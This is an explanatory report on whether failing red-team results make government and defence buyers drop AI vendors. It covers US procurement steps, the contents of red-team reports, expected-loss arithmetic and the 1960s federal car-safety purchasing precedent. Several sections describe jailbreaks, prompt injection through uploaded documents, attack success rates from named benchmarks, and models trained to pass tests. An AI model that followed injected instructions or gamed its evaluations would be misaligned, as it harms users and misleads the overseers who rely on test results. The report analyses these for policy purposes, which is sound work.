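# Government procurement as a lever on AI safety: do bad red-team results deter defence and institutional buyers?

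## How governments buy AI and what a red-team result is

Government procurement is how public bodies choose, contract for and pay for goods and services. They increasingly use it to obtain artificial intelligence, especially general-purpose models that draft text, summarise documents, write code and operate other software. Most agencies buy access to these models from a vendor rather than build them. The vendor may have developed the model itself or put another developer's model in its own product.

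Some people argue that government procurement can do part of a safety regulator's work. They expect a vendor to fix a model that behaves badly in tests before offering it, because otherwise the vendor would lose defence ministries and other large clients. This requires an official to see the test result in time, understand what the testers examined, and have the authority to act on it. The effect therefore depends largely on how a purchase proceeds and what a test result contains.

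Most of the buying and testing discussed below involves five bodies. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can buy from, and says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that bind US agencies. The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys for the armed forces. It has brought eight AI vendors into classified settings, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's AI testing body. NIST's official page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence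 (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government and has about eight times CAISI's funding of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a US benefits agency wants an assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. In April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, set out the steps for such a purchase, from the first statement of need to the closing of the contract, in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025).

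To define its requirement, the agency first convenes officials from acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, law and other fields, who list the risks and make an initial judgment on whether the use is "high-impact". That label covers AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, housing, credit or access to government services. It would cover a system whose output settles who receives a benefit, but probably not an assistant that only tidies the wording of letters. There may be no test results at this point, but the team is deciding what the agency will later test for. If the requirement doesn't mention a failing, the agency will find it hard to hold that failing against a vendor afterwards.

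Market research comes next. Vought asks for demonstrations in conditions close to those of real use, and GSA (2024) had already recommended trying generative AI in testbeds before committing to large purchases. GSA now runs a platform, USAi, on which federal employees can try models from several vendors. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026. A bad red-team result can matter even at this stage. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that his agency red-teams the main models, approves them by "families" and has a safety team to evaluate them. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people who said GSA had kept Grok, xAI's model, off USAi largely because of safety concerns. The benefits agency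 may never learn that GSA has excluded a model in this way.

The agency then publishes a solicitation, the document that invites offers and states what vendors must supply with them. The vendor produces most of the evidence itself, including a usage policy, technical documentation and often a model card, which is a developer's summary of how a model performed in tests and where it falls short. Buyers can ask for more. Pentagon guidance from October 2026 allows acquisition officials to seek information about evaluations and safeguards where the intended use and risk call for it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The vendor may keep an unflattering result to itself if the solicitation does not require it.

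A red-team result has its clearest chance of stopping a sale during selection. Vought tells agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" and to consider building a test environment on their own networks. After a bad result, the evaluators can mark an offer down and the contracting officer, who has the authority to sign for the government, can choose another, but they don't have to. Vought set no minimum score that a model must reach, and the word "practicable" lets a hurried agency test very little.

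Security authorization, the official approval to handle government data, is a stricter requirement. *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, from the consultancy Elevate Consult, explains that FedRAMP, a programme within GSA, reviews a cloud service once for the whole government, and each agency that wants to use the service then issues its own authority to operate. The system may not go live without that authority. The timing varies, though Vought places the agency's approval after the award and before deployment. In August 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was already available through a GSA contract schedule, while its FedRAMP authorization was expected by early November, according to the programme's list of priority services (FedRAMP 2025).

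The contract terms determine whether the agency can keep testing the system after the award. Under Vought's rules, the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, using data the vendor cannot see. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. The agency may leave the testing to the vendor if it monitors the work closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce where practicable.

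Once the assistant is in use, the agency must monitor it. If the use is high-impact and the system misses the government's minimum requirements, the agency must pause or end that use under a companion OMB memorandum, according to National Law Review. Vought also encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one falls short. Poor model performance is one of several grounds for not renewing the contract. An agency that cannot move its data elsewhere will find it hard to let the contract lapse, which is one reason Vought discusses vendor lock-in so often in the memorandum.

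These rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system, so officials buying for classified military use follow other rules and have more discretion. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's approach, argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent assessment of vendors' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

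### What a red-team report contains

An evaluation is any structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers attack the system, or try to make it misbehave, to find failures before others do. They often use jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

A red-team report that is useful to a buyer begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. The attacker might be a claimant who types abuse into a chat window, or a fraudster who hides instructions in an uploaded document, hoping the assistant will follow them. Good results against the claimant are weak evidence that the system will resist the fraudster.

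The main figure in a red-team result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. It can vary widely between threats to the same model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the share of harmful chat requests that drew a violating answer rounds to zero, or 1 to 2% when the user adds a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for models that act through tools, the violation rate was 30%. On AgentDojo, where hostile tools and users try to divert the model from its assigned task to something like leaking private data, attacks succeeded 33% of the time. A buyer who read only the chat figures would get a very favourable impression of the product, even though it might do most of its work through tools.

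An attack with a low success rate is also more likely to work at least once if it is repeated. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This is only an illustration, because real failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, but it shows why a report should give the number of attempts behind each rate.

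Severity has to be judged separately from the success rate, because a rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one success, though only the instructions should worry a ministry. Even counting successes is difficult with agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking the final outcome, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way.

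Buyers most easily overlook the configuration that was tested. A commercial AI product combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and often with filters for inputs and outputs. Testers who remove any of these are testing a different product. In 2025 SplxAI, a company with its own red-teaming platform, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4. Without a system prompt, the model leaked restricted data and followed hostile instructions in over 99% of attempts to make it do so, and SplxAI's lead researcher judged it unsuitable for business use in that state. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also tested without a system prompt, held up better, so the missing prompt does not fully explain Grok 4's results. CyberScoop noted, however, that GPT-4o still scored just 33% for security. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports results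 separately for the programming interface and the web version, and describes how the model behaved once the system prompt contained its refusal policy.

Both sets of figures can be right, but they apply to different purchases. An agency that builds its own tool on the bare model should care about SplxAI's result, while one that buys a finished assistant needs a test of that assistant. Resellers may also add their own system prompts, classifiers and filters. Under current federal rules, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose these additions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Configurations can also change after a test. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic answers after someone at xAI altered its system prompt, and a report completed the week before would have described the old configuration.

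Government testers often test models in a configuration that no agency would deploy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, because CAISI wants to know what a malicious user could do with them. This is a sensible way to study national security risk, but the benefits agency can't use the results to determine how often the finished assistant would comply with a harmful request.

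### Security, capability and safety

A vendor can hold a security authorization, a high capability score and a clean safety result, or any one of these without the others.

The security authorization is about protecting data. According to Microsoft's summary for government customers, FedRAMP's controls cover identity, logging, data protection, configuration and supply chain. The Pentagon has its own Impact Levels for defence data. When FedRAMP began to fast-track AI assistants in August 2025, its criteria included single sign-on, role-based access, separation of customer data and demand from at least five large agencies. None of the criteria concerned what the model would say or do, so a vendor's FedRAMP authorization is no evidence that its model resists jailbreaks.

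A capability score shows whether a model can do the work, but implies little about its safety. While xAI was claiming record results for Grok 4 on difficult academic benchmarks, SplxAI's attacks on the model without a system prompt almost always succeeded. Capability scores have also had an uncertain place in the authorization process. In 2024 FedRAMP dropped a plan to judge AI services on pre-defined benchmarks and turned to model cards instead. GSA announced the change in *Making access to AI a priority*.

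A safety result shows whether the model misbehaves or complies with harmful requests. It can overlap with security and capability results. An attack that makes an assistant email private records to a stranger is both a safety failure and a data breach. CAISI's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons measures capability, but a high score is bad news. The newest Pentagon contract language addresses truthfulness and political neutrality, and a model could meet those requirements while remaining easy to jailbreak.

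### How buying can influence vendors

Governments influence AI vendors most directly through contracts. Procurement rules can turn general expectations into "a condition of selling to the state" (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). For example, a GSA clause in force since 19 October 2026 gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation once they know of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Such conditions influence a vendor that wants to keep the customer, but they work only if someone notices the breach, and the vendor will often be better placed to notice than the agency.

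A buyer can also refuse a model. The effect depends on what the vendor stands to lose. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each charging agencies $1 a year under GSA's OneGov deals, so the immediate loss of revenue could be trivial. Refusals can also be hard to interpret. While xAI was missing from USAi, a GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination", which gives a vendor little idea what it would have to fix.

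Published red-team results reach buyers who ran no tests themselves, as well as journalists and investors. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists for April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped making its findings public by November 2026. Agencies' own results are likely to reach even fewer people. Vought's memorandum stops vendors from writing contracts that forbid an agency to share test results internally, but it does not protect public release.

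Finally, other buyers can copy a standard, so one purchaser's demands can affect far more purchases than its own. FedRAMP exists to allow this kind of reuse. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* describes a "consistent and reusable authorization process" that spares agencies from repeating one another's checks. Safety testing has no equally settled process. Vought provided for a shared repository of tools and contract language, but not for agencies to accept one another's red-team results. In March 2026 CAISI and GSA agreed to develop guidelines for assessing models before deployment, beginning with USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). British buyers cannot leave the testing to UK AISI either, because its tests do not cover how a model will behave in a particular organisation. Raconteur, a business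 magazine, advises buyers to do that testing themselves.

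## The argument that bad test results cost a vendor its government customers

The expectation that vendors will fix faulty models to keep government customers is reasonable only if six things happen in order:

1. Someone tests the model.
2. The test detects the fault.
3. The buyer sees the result.
4. The buyer has an acceptable alternative.
5. The buyer acts on the result, by refusing the model or insisting on a fix.
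6. The loss is large enough to change the vendor's conduct.

Even if each of the first five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, a fault would lead to a lost sale only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The most direct version of this argument is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). The advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and a "greenlight for release". According to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), companies whose models failed the review would lose lucrative contracts. Carson also asked for mandatory reporting and for a Commerce Department office that could impose civil penalties,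 so he evidently did not expect contract conditions alone to be enough.

Other proponents would write safety into the tender. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, proposes excluding any product that fails to comply with international humanitarian law and giving extra points for qualities such as robustness and auditability. She argues that a government has the most influence before it awards the contract, because companies choose their training data, software architecture and testing methods early and find them costly to change later. She adds that companies will pay for responsible design only if states reward it consistently.

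*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that procurement rules require independent audits of frontier developers, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* asks the Pentagon to standardise AI safety thresholds in its procurement cycle. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that large buyers could shape AI by setting testing standards, and compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's pre-market process for medical devices.

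Nearly all of this is advice to build a deterrent, with little evidence that one already exists. Allenhöfer comes closest to claiming that one does. She says every procurement decision already influences how companies design military AI, but she names no vendor that changed a model to win a tender.

The main doubter is Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University Law School. In March, she argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because they bind only the parties that sign them and because the government interprets its own obligations. Three months later, she argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) that federal buying power could turn a voluntary testing scheme into a practical requirement for every major developer. The two positions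 are consistent because she thinks procurement does little to restrain the government but a great deal to make vendors do what the government wants. If she is right, a bad safety result will cost a vendor business when officials want it to, and otherwise may not matter much.

More generally, customers may not reward safety at all. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies act on safety when failures become expensive, but the pressures it lists are lawsuits, fines, staff retention and nervous investors, not lost customers. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the blogger mhdempsey thinks safety failed as a selling point because the labs that moved fastest captured the market. That is one person's opinion and mostly concerns consumers, who have different worries from a defence ministry.

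### Where the chain can break

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily and can walk away at any time. The think tank puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, higher than the Associated Press's figure, and still considers it too small for reliable, systematic testing. Agencies could run their own tests, but they most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Legislators may also weaken the duty to test. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that a defence policy bill would roll back requirements that let the Pentagon check contractors' promises.

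When testers do examine a model, they may miss the fault. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* explains that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but, as testers currently perform it on language models, can't give concrete assurance that a model is safe. A vendor whose model has an unusual fault can therefore reasonably hope that nobody will find it. The AI Now Institute calls red-teaming a "weak substitute" for established military testing, which assesses whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. Vendors may also train their models to pass the test. Tillipman accepts that developers would game a published frontier benchmark almost immediately, and that the prompts and scoring rules should therefore stay confidential.

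Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a test result can deter a purchase only if it reaches someone deciding what to buy. IEEE Spectrum reports that companies tend to make outside red-teamers sign nondisclosure agreements and to describe the results to the public in broad terms. Brundage and colleagues note that even when developers give outside assessors deeper access, the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

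Government clients also withhold audit results. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit by the authors' organisation, Eticas, of a child-welfare system in a Latin American country. The system used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children unlike any in its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institution that commissioned the audit never released it, so a second government considering a similar system would have learned nothing from it. Eticas's published audit of a Brazilian hospital system informed both the system's deployer and a regional policy programme, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard considered the unpublished findings more alarming.

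A buyer that sees a bad result still needs an alternative. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that US commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model, that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. An agency in that position is unlikely to give up a model over a poor jailbreak score. Small buyers have little leverage because losing them does a vendor little harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that a country with a small share of a provider's market may have nobody it can effectively take its demands to.

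Competition between vendors makes it easier for government customers to drop cautious vendors as well as unsafe models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted, according to Tillipman. Just Security noted that defence work usually brings large, stable contracts and political goodwill, so a competitor has a commercial reason to step in when one company declines a use. According to an article in Lawfare, if Anthropic held to its limits on military use, the government would get AI without those limits from someone else. These arguments were about what customers may do with a model, not its test results, but the commercial pressure is similar, because a vendor that delays a release to fix a fault may lose the sale to one that doesn't.

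A buyer that has both the test result and an alternative may still proceed because it values speed more. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who follows that instruction could see a poor safety result and buy the model anyway. Officials may also lack the time to act on the result. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the same strategy, argues that the Pentagon is giving officials more power to waive requirements while retirements, buyouts and staff cuts reduce its capacity to use that power well.

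Procurement is likely to be better at deterring faults that embarrass or endanger the customer than faults that harm others. A ministry buying a drafting assistant has good reason to care whether it leaks records, but less reason to care whether a stranger could use the public version of the same model to plan a cyberattack.

The effect of a bad result also depends on how the buyer uses it. Tillipman distinguishes a pass/fail condition, which a vendor must meet to be eligible, from a scoring advantage, which improves a vendor's rating in the competition. She thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because vendors adapt to it before anyone announces a mandate, and that it can later become a condition. But a vendor whose product is strong enough in other respects can still win with a lower safety score, while failing a condition rules it out unless the agency grants a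 waiver.

Finally, a vendor that faces a real loss may fight the requirement instead of fixing the model. Tillipman reports that industry opposition narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors and slowed its introduction for years. She says contractors rarely stop selling to the government, but they do lobby, protest and litigate over the terms. If that costs less than fixing the model, the threat of losing a contract may produce more lobbying than safety work.

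A regulatory case offers a comparison. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the US government imposed controls on Anthropic over a jailbreak, even though more than 80 cybersecurity executives had called the threat overstated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had deployed a new classifier, a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government early access to future frontier models. The company moved quickly, but it was already under penalty and the government had decided what it wanted in return, whereas a vendor weighing a possible bad result in a future tender can't be sure that it will be penalised or what the buyer would want.

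### When a lost contract costs more than a fix

The last step can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that a bad result loses the sale, *L* the value the vendor would lose and *C* the cost of fixing the fault, including any delay. The threat deters the vendor if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the buyer sees the result, has an alternative and acts. If those three were equally likely, a *p* of 0.1 would give each a chance of about 46%. A vendor that doubts whether testers will find the fault has to discount the loss further. The condition also assumes that the fix removes the risk of losing the sale, so a partial fix is worth less.

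The Pentagon's awards of July 2025 give a realistic value for *L*. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work. Each received a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). xAI received its award a week after Grok gave antisemitic answers.

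OpenAI, for example, had annualised revenue of more than $40 billion in August, according to the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). A $200 million contract is 0.5% of $40 billion. If *p* is 0.1, which is only an assumption, the expected loss is $20 million.

Now suppose that fixing the fault delays a release and costs the vendor 1% of one month's revenue. A month's revenue is about $3.33 billion, so *C* is about $33 million. The vendor saves money by leaving the fault alone. For the fix to save money instead, *L* would have to reach about $333 million, and at least $133 million of that would have to come from customers other than the Pentagon.

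| Chance that a bad result loses the sale | Loss that would justify a $33 million fix | Amount needed beyond the $200 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $667 million | $467 million |
| 10% | $333 million | $133 million |
| About 17% | $200 million | None |
| 50% | $67 million | None |

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is about one in six, the Pentagon contract is enough by itself. The dependence on *p* is the best argument for a pass/fail condition of the kind Carson proposed, since a vendor that expects to fail it has to assume a much higher *p* than one that risks losing a few points. A government can strengthen the threat this way without spending more.

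The vendor's size also matters. If its revenue doubled and the delay still cost 1% of a month's income, the fix would cost about $67 million, but the contract would be worth the same. A vendor earning $1 billion a year would lose less than $1 million from the same proportional delay, so a 10% chance of losing $200 million should easily persuade it to make the fix. Government contracts probably influence vendors most while they are small, although *AI Governance through Markets* warns that the cost of complying with procurement rules can keep small companies out of the market.

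The example favours the argument in one respect, because the $200 million is a ceiling and the government need not spend it all. Tillipman describes Anthropic's award as a two-year prototype agreement, so even if the government spent the full amount evenly over that period, it would bring in $100 million a year, or 0.25% of a revenue of $40 billion.

The $1-a-year OneGov deals with OpenAI and Anthropic make the direct loss smaller still. With *L* at $1, no value of *p* would justify even an hour of an engineer's time. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* criticised the $1 deal for increasing industry capture and argued that it was really about power. The article focused on the effect on federal workers and the public, but the low price also suggests that the vendors expect to gain something else from the relationship. A bad test result would have to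 threaten that future gain to cost the vendor much.

The vendor may not collect the full value of a safer model either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. The firms then negotiate their fees with it, decide how much to spend on safety themselves, and compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents. A firm's cost per unit is

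*a* + *b* / *n*^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the safety penalty and β measures how easily training reduces it. Extra data always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

In this model the developer bears none of the accident costs, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for an AI model that causes them less trouble. The two sides bargain over the fee, so the developer receives only part of the benefit and may invest too little. The firms are trying to take customers from one another, so they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

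That gives the procurement argument some theoretical support, with two limits. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers lower-impact errors such as bad advice or toxic replies. He also assumes that the customers are firms that lose money when the model makes errors. Citizens can't take their benefit claims to a competing agency, so a public agency may pass less of the cost of a bad model back to the vendor.

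### Whether other customers would follow

The reply to this arithmetic is that a government contract is worth far more to a vendor than the government pays for it. In the worked example, other customers would have to withdraw $133 million of business, which is only about a third of 1% of the vendor's annual revenue. It would not be absurd to expect a loss of that size if a defence ministry publicly rejected a model as unsafe.

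Part of the extra value comes from later sales within government. A cheap deal can put an assistant in front of millions of staff, who may rely on it by the time the vendor charges a normal price. One approval can also open many later sales. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that on the day xAI announced its Pentagon award, it also said it had joined GSA's contract schedule, which made its products available to every federal agency. xAI also planned to sell to state and local governments. A refusal that spread through the public sector would cost such a vendor much more than one contract.

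Requirements can also reach companies that never sell to the government directly. An Energy Department clause on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every tier, according to Tillipman. Even without such a clause, a main contractor has good reason to put the same terms in its own contracts, because it can be liable for a false certification if a supplier's model doesn't meet them. A developer that failed a federal requirement could then lose the integrators and software companies that build on its model. The Pentagon's requirements carry particular weight because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Axios observed in *AI policy's new power center* (2026) that they can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

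Tillipman's best precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how far their products complied. Other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Allenhöfer hopes for something similar in military AI if several large states adopt comparable criteria. She likens this to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide.

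In these examples, other buyers adopted a published requirement, but none measures how much business a vendor lost elsewhere after a government rejected its product. Section 508 gave buyers a document they could request and compare. Other buyers have nothing to copy when a red-team result stays inside one agency, and they see only a label when a benchmark is classified. Tillipman stresses that the federal designation for the most capable models under a 2026 executive order is a warning about capability rather than an endorsement, and that outsiders cannot see the threshold used to assign it.

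Some evidence suggests that losing government business doesn't deter other customers. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026, a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, and the company's revenue kept growing. But that dispute was over limits on military use, and the customers who moved to Claude may have admired Anthropic for refusing to drop them. A vendor that lost a contract because its model gave out weapons instructions could not count on the same support.

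A vendor can also confine the repair to the government's version. xAI said in July 2025 that it would build custom models for national security customers to use in classified and other restricted settings. Accessibility features spread to other customers because separate versions were expensive. If a vendor can cheaply add a filter or a different system prompt for one large client, it can satisfy that client and leave the fault in the product everyone else uses.

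## Federal cars and secure computers: two earlier uses of buying power

American carmakers faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when Congress stopped the government from buying cars that lacked certain safety devices. They could fit the devices to government cars alone or to every car they made. Within a few years, a national law required most of the same devices on all new cars. The first national standards drew much of their content from the purchasing rules, but it is harder to show that the purchasing rules changed what carmakers built.

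### The 1964 purchasing law

Carmakers saw little commercial reason to promote safety. In 1956 Ford marketed a car with many safety features under the slogan "Exclusive New Lifeguard Design". According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), the model didn't sell, and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the Department of Transportation, found that manufacturers thought the public wouldn't pay for safer designs and budgeted hardly any money for safety research.

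Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began hearings on car safety in 1956, and his bill became law eight years later. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles for its own use unless they had the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA had a year to publish its first standards, which would take effect a year and 90 days after publication. Later changes required the same notice. The law covered all three branches of government and the District of Columbia, but exempted vehicles for military field training, combat or tactical use. It did not let officials waive a standard to buy a cheaper car or fill an urgent order.

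The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) notes that GSA had held the authority to set such specifications since 1949, but in practice had asked only for accessories that manufacturers already offered as standard or optional equipment. The 1964 law required GSA to set the specifications by a deadline.

The General Services Administration (GSA) published 17 standards on 30 June 1965, two months before the deadline. They applied to 1967 models, from sedans to light trucks, and covered seat belt anchorages, padded dashboards, door latches, dual braking systems and impact-absorbing steering columns. A few, such as exhaust emission control, had little to do with protecting passengers. The catalogue record for GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) gives their effective date as 28 September 1966, a year and 90 days after publication.

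Most of these requirements suited a purchasing rule because an inspector could check them on a finished car, and the car would stay much the same until the next model year. Some could also be written as tests. When regulators later rewrote GSA's steering-column standard for all cars, they specified that a body striking the steering control at 15 miles per hour must not take more than 2,500 pounds of force on the chest. A carmaker could run that test itself and know whether its car would pass. If the car failed, the company was almost certain to lose the government's order, so the chance of a lost sale in the deterrence condition was close to one.

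### From government cars to every car

Procurement does not explain why Congress went on to regulate the whole market. Weingroff attributes the change to Senate hearings, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the scandal that followed when General Motors admitted having Nader investigated. The industry resisted federal legislation until it realised it was losing, according to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, 19 days before GSA's first standards took effect, so nobody could see whether the purchasing rule would have spread through the market by itself.

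GSA's standards were useful to the regulators, who had to work quickly. In *Public Law 89-563* (1966), the U.S. Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to establish national standards. The first ones had to be "based upon existing safety standards", as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later explained to a lawyer who had asked where its fuel tank standard came from.

Bunch and Kubacki trace 16 of the original 22 national standards for passenger cars to GSA, including one that combined GSA's requirements with those of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Most of the other six came from engineering bodies, the Commerce Department or current industry practice. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, also found that the first national standards were essentially adapted from earlier government ones.

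Regulators revised GSA's work. According to NHTSA, GSA's fuel tank standard took effect on 13 October 1967, and a national standard replaced it on 1 January 1968. The national version added a requirement for the tank's connections. The industry sued over the proposed standard for protecting occupants inside the car, and regulators then worked out a replacement with the manufacturers.

GSA had borrowed heavily from existing standards too. GAO says those from the Society of Automotive Engineers and the National Bureau of Standards were instrumental in many of GSA's own. Bunch and Kubacki found that most of the first national standards described equipment manufacturers were already fitting. This made the rules easier to meet, but it also means much of the equipment can't be credited to government purchases.

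The energy-absorbing steering column shows how difficult it is to separate the two. Manufacturers had spent more than eight years on research and development by the time regulators considered a national standard, so they began well before the 1964 law. By then, all General Motors cars and some Chryslers were being built with columns that met the specification. Regulators proposed the standard in December 1966, early in the first model year that GSA's rule covered. The prospect of government orders may have hastened the column's introduction, but manufacturers did not invent it in response to that prospect.

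GAO examined accident records from North Carolina and New York and found 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966 to 1968 model cars than in earlier ones, and 25 to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. It estimated that safety features introduced through the 1970 models had saved about 28,000 lives by the end of 1974, but warned that this was only an approximation. Much of the improvement had causes other than GSA's rule. The 1966 models preceded the rule, and about 30 states had required front seat belts by that model year.

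### What a small share of the market could buy

The government bought only a small share of the country's cars. GSA was buying about 50,000 vehicles a year by 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). That is about 0.5% of the roughly 9.6 million cars that GAO's sales figures imply Americans bought in an average year from 1966 to 1974. The percentage is a rough guide because the two figures come from different decades.

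A share that small could still influence carmakers when compliance was cheap and they had time to prepare. GSA's rule gave them 15 months' notice and let them leave their other cars unchanged. Carmakers had more trouble with the national standards, and Ford told regulators in January 1967 that the serious problem in most cases was the time allowed.

The government had less leverage when its terms were unattractive. Federal law capped the wholesale price of a new government sedan at $1,500, and by early 1968 rising prices had made that limit a problem. Walberg (1968) reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that GSA had told a Senate subcommittee it was considering compact cars, possibly including foreign models, because of the price limit and a lack of bids. Carmakers with millions of other customers could decline to sell to the government.

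Once national standards existed, GSA stopped using its purchases to go beyond them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) recommended that GSA "again" set advanced standards for government vehicles, and that the Department of Transportation use the experience to develop higher standards for everyone. The purchasing rule remains law (PolicyRisk, *Title 40, §17102*), but a rule that only repeats what every new car must have gives manufacturers no further reason to improve.

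### Paying for airbags

GSA used its buying power again in the 1980s, when it ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver airbags, which few Americans could buy at the time. NHTSA paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) estimated at $1,050 a car, or about $5.25 million for the fleet. The 1964 law had threatened carmakers with the loss of a sale, whereas this programme paid one of them to supply a new safety device.

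In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (Dole, 1985), Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, said she hoped that the programme would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted one and that private companies would order similar fleets.

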